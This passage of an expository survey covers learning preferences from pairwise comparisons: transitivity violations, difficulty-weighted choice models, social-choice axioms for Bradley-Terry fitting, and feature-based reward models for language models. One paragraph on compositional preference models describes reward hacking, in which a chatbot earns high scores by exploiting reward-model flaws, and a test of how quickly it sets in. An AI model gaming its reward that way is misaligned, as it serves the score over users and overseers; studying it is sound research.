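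Percentages like those for the rectangles pool the answers of many people, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si 2026) shows that pooling alone can produce violations. In an experiment by John Clithero, 31 people each compared every pair of 17 snacks once. They picked KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61 percent of the time. KitKat and Fruit Snacks may be hard to compare, but the same figures would also result if over half of the people preferred chocolate, the rest preferred fruit, and most people liked KitKat better than M&M's. In that case, each person could still be following a score perfectly.

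Of the 680 groups of three snacks, 42 percent violated strong stochastic transitivity. Some of these violations must be due to chance, since a percentage based on 31 answers has a standard error of up to 9 points. All 680 groups were consistent with each person having their own scores for the snacks. Another part of the experiment supports this explanation. Clithero asked the same people ten times whether they preferred Fruit Snacks to a certain chocolate bar, and ten times whether they preferred M&M's to it. Twenty-six of the 31 never changed either answer, but they disagreed with each other. Nine ranked Fruit Snacks above the bar and the bar above M&M's, while six had the reverse order.

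Si found a similar pattern in a study of which distorted image looks most like an original. About 30 percent of the groups of three violated strong stochastic transitivity, but disagreement between people could explain all but 0.1 percent of the groups. For three options, the test for such disagreement is the same as the test above for changing rankings. The rectangles also pass, since 0.85 + 0.50 + 0.33 is 1.68, so in principle some inmates may have overestimated one shape and some the other.

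Cousins and colleagues fit a separate model to each person, so violations that come only from pooling don't count against them. A 2012 experiment by Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer, which He and Natenzon also describe, is more of a problem. The researchers adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk gamble for each of 21 students at Caltech until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then compared both gambles with others that were slightly better or worse than the low-risk one:

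| Other gamble | Chosen over the low-risk gamble | Chosen over the high-risk gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the low-risk gamble | 95% | 78% |
| Worse than the low-risk gamble | 4% | 33% |

If a student's two adjusted gambles have the same score, any third gamble must beat both equally often. This is true for each student, so it is also true of the average, however much the students differ. A mistake in the adjustment doesn't easily explain the results either. The high-risk gamble would need a higher score than the low-risk one to explain the first row, but a lower score to explain the second. Only large mistakes in opposite directions for different students could produce both rows.

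### Models with a term for difficulty

He and Natenzon analyse a model that can reproduce these patterns, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976. It is called moderate utility:

H(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

F is an increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t), and d is a distance between the options. For a given gap in value, the choice probability is closer to 1/2 when the options are further apart. If F is logistic, the rectangle data imply that L is about 2.4 times as far from R as from M.

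Their main theorem is that, for a finite list of options, choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if a person picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, the probability that they pick x over z is higher than the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal. The rectangles satisfy it, because 67 percent is more than 50. With five options, the condition excludes more than 16 out of 17 of the orderings of choice probabilities that weak stochastic transitivity allows. A 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that people often satisfy the weak and moderate conditions but frequently violate the strong one.

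Moderate utility doesn't use features, so it gives a modeller no way to predict the distance between two new options. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, fill this gap. Their idea is that a comparison is hard when each option has large advantages over the other. For options with several features, they measure difficulty by adding up the sizes of all the advantages:

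H(x, y) = G( Σ βₖ(xₖ − yₖ) / Σ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)| ).

The top of the fraction is the gap between two linear scores with weights βₖ. The bottom ignores the signs, so the ratio always lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 when x is at least as good as y on every feature and better on at least one. For a ratio r of zero or more, their preferred choice of G is

G(r) = (1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ)(1 − r)^γ,

where κ is the error rate on the easiest comparisons and γ controls the curvature.

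The first kidney example shows how this differs from a difference of scores. Patient A led by 1.5 points on dependents and trailed by 0.5 on life-years and 0.6 on waiting. Now compare this pair with two patients who differ only in life-years, 14 against 10. The gap is 0.4 points in both cases. With invented values of κ = 0.02 and γ = 2, the predictions are:

| | A against B | 14 life-years against 10 |
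|---|---|---|
| Gap in score | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum of all advantages | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Ratio | 0.15 | 1 |
| Logistic difference of scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shubatt and Yang's model | 0.64 | 0.98 |

Shubatt and Yang also start from axioms: moderate transitivity, continuity, linearity and two conditions about tradeoffs, called dominance and simplification. Under dominance, choices are most consistent when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature. Under simplification, a comparison gets easier when the same total gap is concentrated in fewer features. For example, with equal weights, (10, 7, 9) beats (3, 15, 5) by 3 points, but the two options' advantages on individual features add up to 19. Replacing the first option with (3, 14, 9) keeps the 3-point gap but reduces that sum to 5.

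Tests of the model covered large sets of choices between goods with several features, between gambles, and between payments at different times. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer if the problem had the most severe tradeoffs than if it had the least severe. The model explained 70 percent of the predictable variation in choices between goods and over 90 percent in the other two domains. Adding noise that increases with the severity of the tradeoff to the leading models of gambles and delayed payments improved their predictions by 10 to 22 percent. For the goods, the experimenters fixed what each feature was worth, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain the results.

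The model is probably too simple, because it predicts that people choosing between two otherwise identical patients will pick the one who would gain more years just as reliably when the difference is one year as when it is twenty. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that some advantages are easier to see than others. They also didn't test moral choices. Still, someone modelling kidney decisions could keep the editing rules of Cousins and colleagues and divide the gap in scores by the sum of all the advantages. A first test could use the repeated kidney questions to check whether people change their answers more often on pairs with larger tradeoffs when the gap in scores is the same.

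### Do features count separately?

Difficult comparisons don't imply that features interact. In both Tversky's additive-difference model and Shubatt and Yang's model, a feature on which two patients are equal adds nothing to any of the sums. Both models therefore satisfy the repaired version of noninteractive compositionality, even though their preferences can't be written as a difference of scores. So violations of strong stochastic transitivity aren't a reason to add context features.

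There is separate evidence that features interact in moral choices. Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths (2020) studied part of the Moral Machine data, a collection of about forty million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare. They trained a neural network on the answers and looked for cases where a simpler, more readable model disagreed with it. One effect they found this way, and then confirmed in a separate experiment, was an "age of responsibility". People hold crossing the road illegally against adults more than against children. An additive score can't represent this, because the effect of crossing illegally depends on age.

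These data also pool many people, and pooling can create apparent interactions even if every individual has an additive score. There is less evidence from individuals, mainly the two kidney interviewees who linked child dependents to age and the curves fitted to participant P4. Nobody seems to have run the direct test on individuals, with questions that vary only one or two features.

### Would people stand by the axioms?

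Cousins and colleagues call their first three axioms prescriptive, meaning that many people would want their decisions to satisfy them. They don't claim that violating one is necessarily a failure of reasoning. On this view, experiments that find violations show how people choose when hurried, confused or distracted, while a model for AI alignment should capture the judgment people would endorse on reflection.

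This is convincing for complementarity, since hardly anyone would defend giving a kidney to a patient for being on the left. Philosophers disagree about transitivity, and *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) reviews the debate. Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than" and argued that we could hardly make sense of either if it weren't transitive. Paul Anand replied that preference might be more like sport, where the weakest of three teams can have just the right players to beat the strongest. Veit concludes that no single theory of rationality can settle the question and that the answer depends on the purpose of the model. Kidney allocation provides a practical reason to want transitivity. If F, G and K all need the same kidney, someone who tallies will prefer another patient whichever one receives it.

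Whether people themselves want to be transitive is an empirical question. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) studied it in an experiment with 110 people, in three stages:

1. Participants chose which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. The rules included six standard axioms, such as transitivity, and for each axiom a control rule that was roughly its opposite. A rule they chose could later determine their payment.
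2. They chose between lotteries designed to produce violations.
3. The experimenters showed them any conflict between their choices and their rules. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants adopted the standard axioms 85 percent of the time and the control rules 10 percent of the time. In 468 lottery decisions, they violated an axiom they had adopted. They changed the choice to fit the axiom in 218 of these, gave up the axiom in 59, and did neither in the other 191. For control rules, they changed the choice in only 25 of 124 cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

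Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one axiom at a time. They found robust evidence that people correct violations of the axiom more often than violations of its control for only two of the six axioms. These were transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which states that adding a third option shouldn't reverse the choice between the first two. They then repeated the experiment for the second axiom only, online with 451 people in the United States. They left out transitivity because so few people had adopted and then violated its control rule that a comparison would have been difficult.

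| Online replication, irrelevant alternatives | Axiom | Control rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the rule | 78% | 51% |
| Share of violations corrected by changing the choice | 21% | 7% |

The difference in corrections is statistically clear, so the original finding holds up for this axiom. But the finding gives only modest support to the idea that the axiom describes people's considered judgment. On average, people who had adopted the axiom and then violated it left about four-fifths of their violations uncorrected. At least 29 percent of participants must have adopted both the axiom and its opposite, which suggests that some agreed to rules rather easily. People who adopted the axiom also violated it about as often as those who didn't (18 versus 19 percent of the time).

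The transitivity result is also less general than it looks. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three transitivity tests one lottery was clearly better than the others, so the few violations were probably slips of attention. People may be less willing to give up cyclic preferences that come from a rule they use on purpose, such as tallying or ignoring small differences.

More importantly, none of these experiments tested the axioms that Cousins and colleagues use. The "independence" axiom in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study concerned lotteries, not features of an option. The interviewee who counted dependents only if the patient would live at least ten years had a reason, and might well stand by her rule. Weak transitivity concerns choice probabilities, and it is hard to see how one could show a person that choosing L over R 67 percent of the time instead of 85 was a mistake. Someone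 who thought the question through might want to choose L every time. If people's considered judgment is a ranking that they would always follow, the first three axioms can't describe it, because together they rule out any choice made with certainty. The older theory of Debreu, Luce and Tukey, which derives an additive score from a ranking alone, would suit such a judgment better.

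## What happens when priorities conflict or many people's answers are pooled?

Cousins and colleagues fit a separate model to each person, but many projects train one model on everyone's answers. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a kidney study by Rachel Freedman and colleagues that did this. The researchers fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to online workers' choices between pairs of patients, and a kidney-exchange algorithm used the resulting ranking to prioritise patients. Pooling lets each person answer fewer questions, but the pooled answers can violate the axioms even if each person's answers satisfy them.

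### A pool of additive people

Suppose that half of a group gives 3 points for each dependent and ignores everything else. The other half gives 3 points for each five years on the waiting list and ignores everything else. Everyone has an additive score and a logistic σ. Write a patient as (dependents, five-year periods waited):

| First patient chosen over second | Dependents half | Waiting half | Pool |
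|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) over (0, 1) | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.726 |
| (0, 1) over (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.726 |
| (1, 1) over (0, 0) | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

Odds multiply along a chain in a Bradley-Terry model, so the first two rows, at 2.65 to 1 each, imply odds of 7.04 to 1 for the third, or a probability of 0.876 instead of 0.953. Training finds the closest fit, so a model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons would predict 0.765, 0.765 and 0.914, all three of which are wrong.

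These three comparisons rule out only the logistic σ, but adding a fourth patient, (2, 0), rules out every other σ too. The pool splits evenly between (2, 0) and (1, 1), because each half is 95 percent sure and the halves disagree. The two patients must therefore have the same score. Equal scores would make the pool pick each of them over (0, 0) equally often, but it picks (1, 1) 95 percent of the time and (2, 0) only 75 percent.

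The pool does satisfy the repaired axiom about features. When two patients differ only in dependents, half the group chooses by dependents and the other half guesses, however long both patients have waited. So the direct test for interactions, which varies one feature at a time, still works on pooled answers if the same people answer all the questions. A fitted score is less reliable, because it can show an interaction that nobody in the group has. Suppose we fit a Bradley-Terry model with an unrestricted score to equal numbers of every comparison among the nine profiles with 0, 1 or 2 of each feature. A first dependent is then worth 0.98 points for a patient who has not waited and 0.79 for one who has waited five years.

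Fitting an additive model to each person and averaging the predicted probabilities would reproduce every number in the table. But a hospital would still need a rule for choosing a patient when the two halves disagree.

### Axioms for the fitting procedure

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, judges such rules by axioms. These axioms differ from those of Cousins and colleagues because they apply to the procedure that turns a dataset into scores, and not to one person's choices. Noothigattu and colleagues study four of them:

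- Pareto efficiency: if a beats b more often than it loses to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other option, then a scores at least as high as b.
- Monotonicity: adding a comparison in which a beats b never lowers a, or raises b, relative to any other option.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking.
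- Separability: if a scores higher than b in each of two datasets, it also does so when they are combined.

When each option has its own freely chosen score, fitting either a Bradley-Terry model or Thurstone's bell-curve model satisfies the first two and fails the last two. To see why Pareto efficiency holds, suppose it requires a to rank above b, but a has the lower score. Swapping the two scores would make the observed answers more likely, so the original scores were not the best fit.

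To see why majority consistency fails, suppose that 100 people rank patients S, T and U. Fifty-one people rank them S, T, U, nine rank them S, U, T, and forty rank them T, U, S. Sixty people put S first, so S beats each of the others 60 to 40. But T beats U 91 to 9. Altogether S wins 120 comparisons and T wins 131. A fitted Bradley-Terry model has to match each option's total number of wins, so when all pairs are compared equally often, the option with more wins gets the higher score. T therefore comes first. (Voting theorists know this way of ranking as the Borda count.)

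The example in the paper has the same pattern but compares T and U more often than the other pairs. The 100 people above show that the result doesn't depend on such unequal numbers, although Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) write in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that it depends strongly on them. The failure also isn't rare. Noothigattu and colleagues drew random datasets of three options with a consistent majority ranking, and Bradley-Terry fitting departed from that ranking in 16.6 percent of them.

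Separability fails for a similar reason. Suppose S beats U by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. In the first, U also beats T by 100 to 1, and in the second, T beats S by 100 to 1. S ranks above U in each dataset alone. When the datasets are combined, U ranks above T and T above S, because the two lopsided results outweigh S's 12 to 8 lead over U. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behaviour perfectly sensible, which seems right. They treat Pareto efficiency and monotonicity as essential and the other two axioms as optional.

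### When the score has to use features

Pareto efficiency is no longer guaranteed once the score must be a function of features. Ge and colleagues study the linear case, which they call linear social choice. Each voter ranks the options by their own linear score, and the procedure must return a ranking that some linear score can produce. Their Pareto axiom requires the result to rank a above b whenever every voter does. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both this axiom and majority consistency, as can fitting with any other loss from a broad class of convex functions.

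Here is a small example of how this happens. Sixty percent of voters give 1 point for each ten hours a week that a patient could work after the transplant and 1 point for each dependent. The other 40 percent look only at work and favour patients who could work less, because they see them as worse off. A linear Bradley-Terry model is trained on all comparisons among patients 1, 2 and 3:

| Patient | Work (tens of hours) | Dependents | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Fitted score |
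|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (new) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

Voters split 60 to 40 on each of the three training pairs. The best fit has a gap of 0.27 both between patients 1 and 2 and between patients 2 and 3. Patients 1 and 2 differ by ten hours of work, while patients 2 and 3 differ by ten hours and a dependent. Since the ten hours already account for the whole gap, the model gives dependents a weight of zero. Every voter prefers patient 4 to patient 5, but the model ranks patient 5 higher.

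Patients 4 and 5 were not in the training data, so the missing comparison could explain the failure. The proof by Ge and colleagues rules out this explanation by adding near-copies of the training options. Everyone agrees on one of the added pairs, but its two options are so close together that the model incurs almost no penalty for getting them wrong. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains an incorrect value for a weight vector, which can be corrected without losing the result.

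Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options that a majority ranks below it. The rule fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it picks the option with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear score could put there while keeping the places already filled and the order of every pair on which everyone agrees. A computer can do this by solving a modest number of linear programs. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it requires knowing which pairs are unanimous. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice in each pair can satisfy the Pareto axiom.

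Majority consistency is a debatable goal, however. If 60 percent of voters share a ranking, the axiom makes it the group's ranking regardless of how the other 40 percent vote. In the example with S, T and U, one could defend putting T first because only nine people rank T last, while forty rank S last.

Another option is to fit an additive model to each person and average the scores. The average is also additive, and if every person's score is higher for patient 4 than for patient 5, so is the average. In the example, averaging the voters' points gives patient 4 a score of 1.2 and patient 5 a score of 0.2. The negative theorem doesn't apply, because this procedure models each person separately before combining the scores. The difficulty is putting everyone's scores in a common unit. A Bradley-Terry model gives larger scores to someone who answers more consistently, so that person would have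 more influence on the average. Whoever combines the scores has to decide whether this is fair or rescale them first.

### Would a more flexible score or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that using a more flexible score function does not by itself guarantee the axioms. Both can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and the Pareto axiom can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights.

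In the polynomial example, two thirds of the voters want more of feature 1 and one third want more of feature 2. The options lie on several lines, and along each line every extra unit of feature 1 comes with two fewer units of feature 2. The score −x₁ − x₂ penalizes both features, but it rises along these lines as feature 1 increases, so it matches the majority's preferences there. The example has enough options that no other polynomial of the chosen degree fits as well. But the data also contain two options that lie very close together, one of which has slightly more of both features. Every voter prefers that option, yet the fitted score ranks it below the other. Restricting the polynomials to additive ones wouldn't help, because −x₁ − x₂ is already a sum over features.

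The same problem can affect a single voter if the modeller caps the size of the weights. Suppose someone gives 0.5 points per unit of feature 1 and 1 point per unit of feature 2, and the options are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). They rank the third option just above the second. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on feature 1, because that separates (1, 0) from the other two, and it wrongly ranks the second option above the third. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the cap to a limited budget, which goes mainly to large or frequent differences between options. A modeller has to limit the weights of anyone who never contradicts themselves, so models fitted to individuals aren't completely safe from this problem. When voters disagree, the loss itself acts as a cap because it penalises large gaps on disputed pairs.

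They also prove that, under some further assumptions, a fitted linear score respects unanimity if the differences between compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Majority consistency can still fail. This is a reason to choose questions carefully, though real options rarely allow such perfect balance.

To measure how far the scores must depart from linearity, Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data unchanged, add a correction to each option's linear score, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. For example, if three options have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear score can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and any ranking that puts the middle option first requires a correction. The corrections are useless for new options, so a second version also tries to reduce the mistakes that the linear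 part makes alone. On a dataset of human deliberations, that linear part had 16 percent fewer violations of the axioms than ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fitting.

Two other proposals from 2025 change how the loss weights comparisons. Nasipuri and colleagues report that Xiao and colleagues count only the majority's choice in each pair, and that this satisfies both axioms if the score is unrestricted. Hollender and Kraiczy report that Procaccia and colleagues reweight comparisons so that adding near-copies of an option doesn't distort the result.

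### One person with several priorities

One person's priorities can also conflict. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si model someone who is asked about single cases but cares about the whole decision rule, which specifies what to do in every case. The person has several priorities, and each priority j has a weight ωⱼ and a value uⱼ(F) for every rule F. The weights add up to 1.

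When asked to choose between y and y′ in one case, the person goes through three steps:

1. For each priority, imagine what the rule might do in all other cases, and work out how much better or worse the whole rule becomes if it picks y here. Combine the results, for example by averaging over all possible rules.
2. Add up the weighted evidence for y, called s⁺, and separately the weighted evidence for y′, called s⁻.
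3. If s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold τᵣ, the person is indifferent. Otherwise, if the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than a fraction τ_κ of their sum, the person is conflicted. In all other cases they have a clear preference.

Two comparisons from earlier show the difference between indifference and conflict. Patient A's advantages over patient B add up to 1.5 points and B's over A to 1.1, while 14 life-years beat 10 by 0.4 points with nothing on the other side. Treat each feature as a priority and suppose that life-years vary by at most 20, so that the advantages can add up to at most 1.5 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 4.1 points. Dividing by 4.1 puts them on the scale of the model:

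| | A against B | 14 life-years against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the first patient | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Evidence for the second patient | 0.27 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| State if both thresholds are 0.25 | conflict | indifference |

The difference divided by the sum is Shubatt and Yang's ratio, so choosing between A and B is hard in both models. The other pair is easy in Shubatt and Yang's model but too trivial to matter in this one.

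Flanigan and Si prove that difference-of-scores models are exactly the special case in which both thresholds are zero and every priority is perfectly separable. A priority is perfectly separable if the value of choosing y over y′ in one case never depends on what the rule does in other cases. They prove one direction by adding up the scores of the choices over all cases to get a single priority. For the other direction, they note that each separable priority gives each choice a fixed value, and they use the weighted sum of those values as the score.

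Separability across cases is different from additivity across features. The interviewee who counts dependents only if the patient would gain ten years has separable priorities, because she judges each pair of patients without considering any other pair, but the features still interact in her judgments. The theorem relates one class of models to another. It doesn't derive either class from behaviour, so it gives no new test of choice probabilities.

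### A priority that single comparisons can't reveal

Proportionality is a priority that isn't separable. Suppose there are two kidneys, and for each of them one patient from the north of a region and one from the south. Someone thinks that 55 percent of kidneys should go north, because slightly more people live there, and dislikes deviations from this. Following Flanigan and Si, let the value of a rule be minus the sum of the squared deviations:

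| First kidney | Second kidney | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| north | south | −0.005 |
| south | north | −0.005 |
| north | north | −0.405 |
| south | south | −0.605 |

Suppose a person is asked where the first kidney should go. North is better by 0.6 if the second kidney goes south, but south is better by 0.4 if the second goes north. A person who gives both possibilities equal weight leans north by 0.1, and does the same when asked about the second kidney. A learner who fits a score to these answers concludes that being from the north counts in a patient's favour and sends both kidneys north, even though the person wanted one to go north and one south.

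If the target were exactly half, the two gaps would be 0.5 and −0.5 and would cancel, so the answers would contain no trace of the priority. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels like this in every question, no number of single comparisons can reveal its weight. In one of their examples, a person cares mostly about equality and slightly about favouring relatives, and the learner detects only the preference for relatives. When the evidence doesn't cancel completely, a learner could in principle interpret it correctly if the person had described the priority beforehand.

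This is a serious limit on additive models of individuals. An additive score can perfectly fit the answers of the person who wants 55 percent, so no test of the axioms would uncover the mistake. But the example depends on how people deal with missing information. A real participant might remember sending the last kidney north and send the next one south. An experimenter could also state in each question how earlier kidneys were shared out. The share so far would then be a context feature, which the models of Cousins and colleagues can include.

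### Letting people say that they can't decide

Conflict and indifference cause problems even when all priorities are separable, because most studies force people to choose. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 kidney interviews. Eight interviewees showed these signs in at least two of their three comparisons.

In their first simulation, they created 40 people with random weights on five features and set both thresholds to 0.25. The learner assumed an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and chose informative questions. The simulated people answered as the learner expected when they had a clear preference, but used some other method when they were undecided. The losses in the table are shares of the gap in value between the best and worst available patient:

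| Method when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the weightiest priority that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the patient most similar to oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned models therefore chose well on average, but their weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. For simulated people who fell back on their weightiest priority, the model exaggerated that priority in 38 of 40 runs. The additive form did not cause these errors, since every simulated person had a linear score. For individual kidney models, the results suggest that a model can be accurate and still misrepresent what someone cares about, which is a problem if the person is supposed to inspect it.

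The second simulation let people report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, was:

| How the learner handled indecision | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Used reports of conflict and indifference | 0.014 |
| Forced answers from people who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly | 0.16 |
| Dropped questions that people couldn't decide | 0.34 |

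The learner that used the reports had already brought the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. It did almost as well when people could give only a general "undecided" answer, or when it had to learn the thresholds too. Forced answers worked better only at the highest thresholds, when people were undecided about nearly everything.

Reports of conflict help because they limit the weights from both sides. At a threshold of 0.4, if someone reports a conflict in choosing between patients A and B, neither patient's advantages add up to more than 2.33 times the other's. A clear preference for A limits the ratio in only one direction.

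The real gain is probably smaller. The simulated people made random errors when choosing a patient or reporting conflict, but never about indifference, so each answer showed with certainty whether the total evidence was above the threshold. No real person could guarantee that. Flanigan and Si also warn that real people might say "undecided" to save effort, and that the benefit could shrink if the learner asked random questions, as the kidney experiments mostly did. When Duncan McElfresh and colleagues offered that option in kidney comparisons in 2021, participants chose it often.

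## Can the approach be used for feedback on language models?

Cousins and colleagues mention language models as one use of learning preferences from comparisons, but all their experiments concern kidney patients. Their theorems assume that each option is already a list of feature values, which a chatbot's answer is not. Several research groups have still built reward models that score answers feature by feature, but they chose this form because people can inspect it or because it predicted well, and didn't derive it from axioms. Applying the axioms to these models would extend the kidney work in a way that nobody has tested.

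### What the theorems need

The theorems assume a fixed list of d features, an option for every combination of their values, and the ability to change one feature while the others stay the same. An experimenter asking about kidney patients meets these conditions by inventing the patients and showing their features in a table.

Suppose instead that a user asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, so a correct answer needs a warning. An annotator compares two answers:

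| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | gives the warning | states that it is always safe |
| Length | 90 words | 10 words |
| Tone | formal | cheerful |

The annotator might pick A because it tells the user to ask a pharmacist, an attribute that isn't in the table. Adding a row for this wouldn't help with the next prompt, which may ask for a poem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal judge for whom the relevant attributes and their weights depend on the prompt and the two answers.

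The weights on features can vary with the prompt without harm, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt and each prompt can have its own additive score. Pukdee and colleagues likewise state their condition for a Bradley-Terry model separately for each prompt. It is worse if the weights depend on which two answers are compared. If the weight on tone changes with the rival answer, for example, an answer no longer has a score of its own.

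Some combinations of features may not exist. For example, ten words are hardly enough to explain which drugs ibuprofen affects. Suppose that an accurate answer must be long, while a wrong one can be long or short. An additive score can then always fit the three kinds of answer, because there are only two gaps between their scores and it can match one with the points for accuracy and the other with the points for length. No experiment with these answers could therefore show whether accuracy and length interact. If the data also lack long wrong answers, the modeller can't separate the effects of the two features, because giving 2 points for accuracy and none for length leads to the same predictions as the reverse.

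It is also hard to change only one feature of a text. A formal version of answer B, such as "Ibuprofen is compatible with blood pressure medication", also sounds more authoritative, which may make the error harder to notice or forgive. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes a survey platform that has a language model write a text for each chosen combination of features. An experimenter could generate chatbot answers in the same way, with several versions of each combination so that accidental differences average out. But if the cheerful versions are always vaguer too, averaging won't remove that difference.

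### Adding up ratings

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate each answer on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and also used the answer's length. They then fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model to the differences in ratings.

One of their examples compares two answers to a question about what one can create with Java. The first is a full sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the second is the single word "Robots". The three features with the largest weights contribute as follows:

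| Feature | Full sentence | "Robots" | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 1.69 | −0.57 | 0.187 | 0.42 |

These add up to 0.83, so the three features alone would give the full sentence a 70 percent chance of winning.

To compare this model with a standard reward model, the researchers had each one pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model. Another language model, Claude 2, then judged whether the pick was better than a random one of the 16:

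| Model that picks the answer | Win rate, assistant conversations | Win rate, forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Features rated by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Features rated by Flan-T5-XL | 74% | 58% |
| Standard reward model built on Flan-T5-XL | 59% | 56% |

The last two rows use the same underlying language model and the same comparisons. The feature-based model is clearly ahead on assistant conversations, but on forum questions the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The feature-based model also draws on what the language model has already learned about factuality or readability, so its lead may come more from the ratings than from adding them up. No people judged the results, a limitation Go and colleagues acknowledge.

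They also checked for reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They treated an existing reward model as the true standard, trained both kinds of model on its judgments, and used each to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. Both models' scores drifted away from the true standard, but the feature-based model's drifted later and less. Having only 14 weights probably helps, because it leaves less room to fit chance patterns in the data.

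The weights are harder to interpret than they look. Helpfulness has the largest weight when GPT-3.5 does the rating, but "helpful" is close to what the annotators were judging. If overall quality counts as a feature, every score is additive, so assuming an additive form rules nothing out. With Flan-T5-XL as the rater, the largest weight is +0.42, on a feature called "fail-to-consider-context". Taken literally, this means that people like answers that ignore the context. The scale may be reversed, since in the Java example GPT-3.5 gave the full sentence 2.1 on this feature and "Robots" −0.2.

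### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM whose weights change with the prompt. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, they argue, and much less when it asks for help with mathematics. They built the model in four steps:

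1. Take an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, based on Llama-3 8B, and keep its internal representation of each answer fixed.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts 19 ratings from this representation, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The ratings come from eight datasets.
3. Subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, so that the result doesn't correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset.
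4. Train a small network, called a gate, that turns the prompt into 19 weights. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

The score of an answer y to a prompt p is then

h(p, y) = g₁(p)r₁(p, y) + … + g₁₉(p)r₁₉(p, y),

where gᵢ is a weight from the gate and rᵢ is an adjusted rating. For any one prompt this is a linear score. The prompt works like a context feature in the theorem of Cousins and colleagues, except that the gate can produce different weights for every prompt.

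On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its representation. It gained most on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and did slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). But ArmoRM was also trained on the 19 sets of ratings and ten datasets of comparisons. The published comparison doesn't include a version with the same data and fixed weights, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

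The 19 ratings are also less separate than they look in the formula. Each is a weighted sum of the same few thousand internal numbers, so for a given prompt the whole score is also a weighted sum of those numbers. An ordinary reward model computes its score the same way, but with one set of weights for all prompts. Splitting the score into 19 named ratings makes it easier to inspect, but doesn't guarantee that one rating can change without the others changing. Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, which is why they added step 3. That correction works on average, but it could still take points from answer A for its extra 80 words, even though those words contain the warning.

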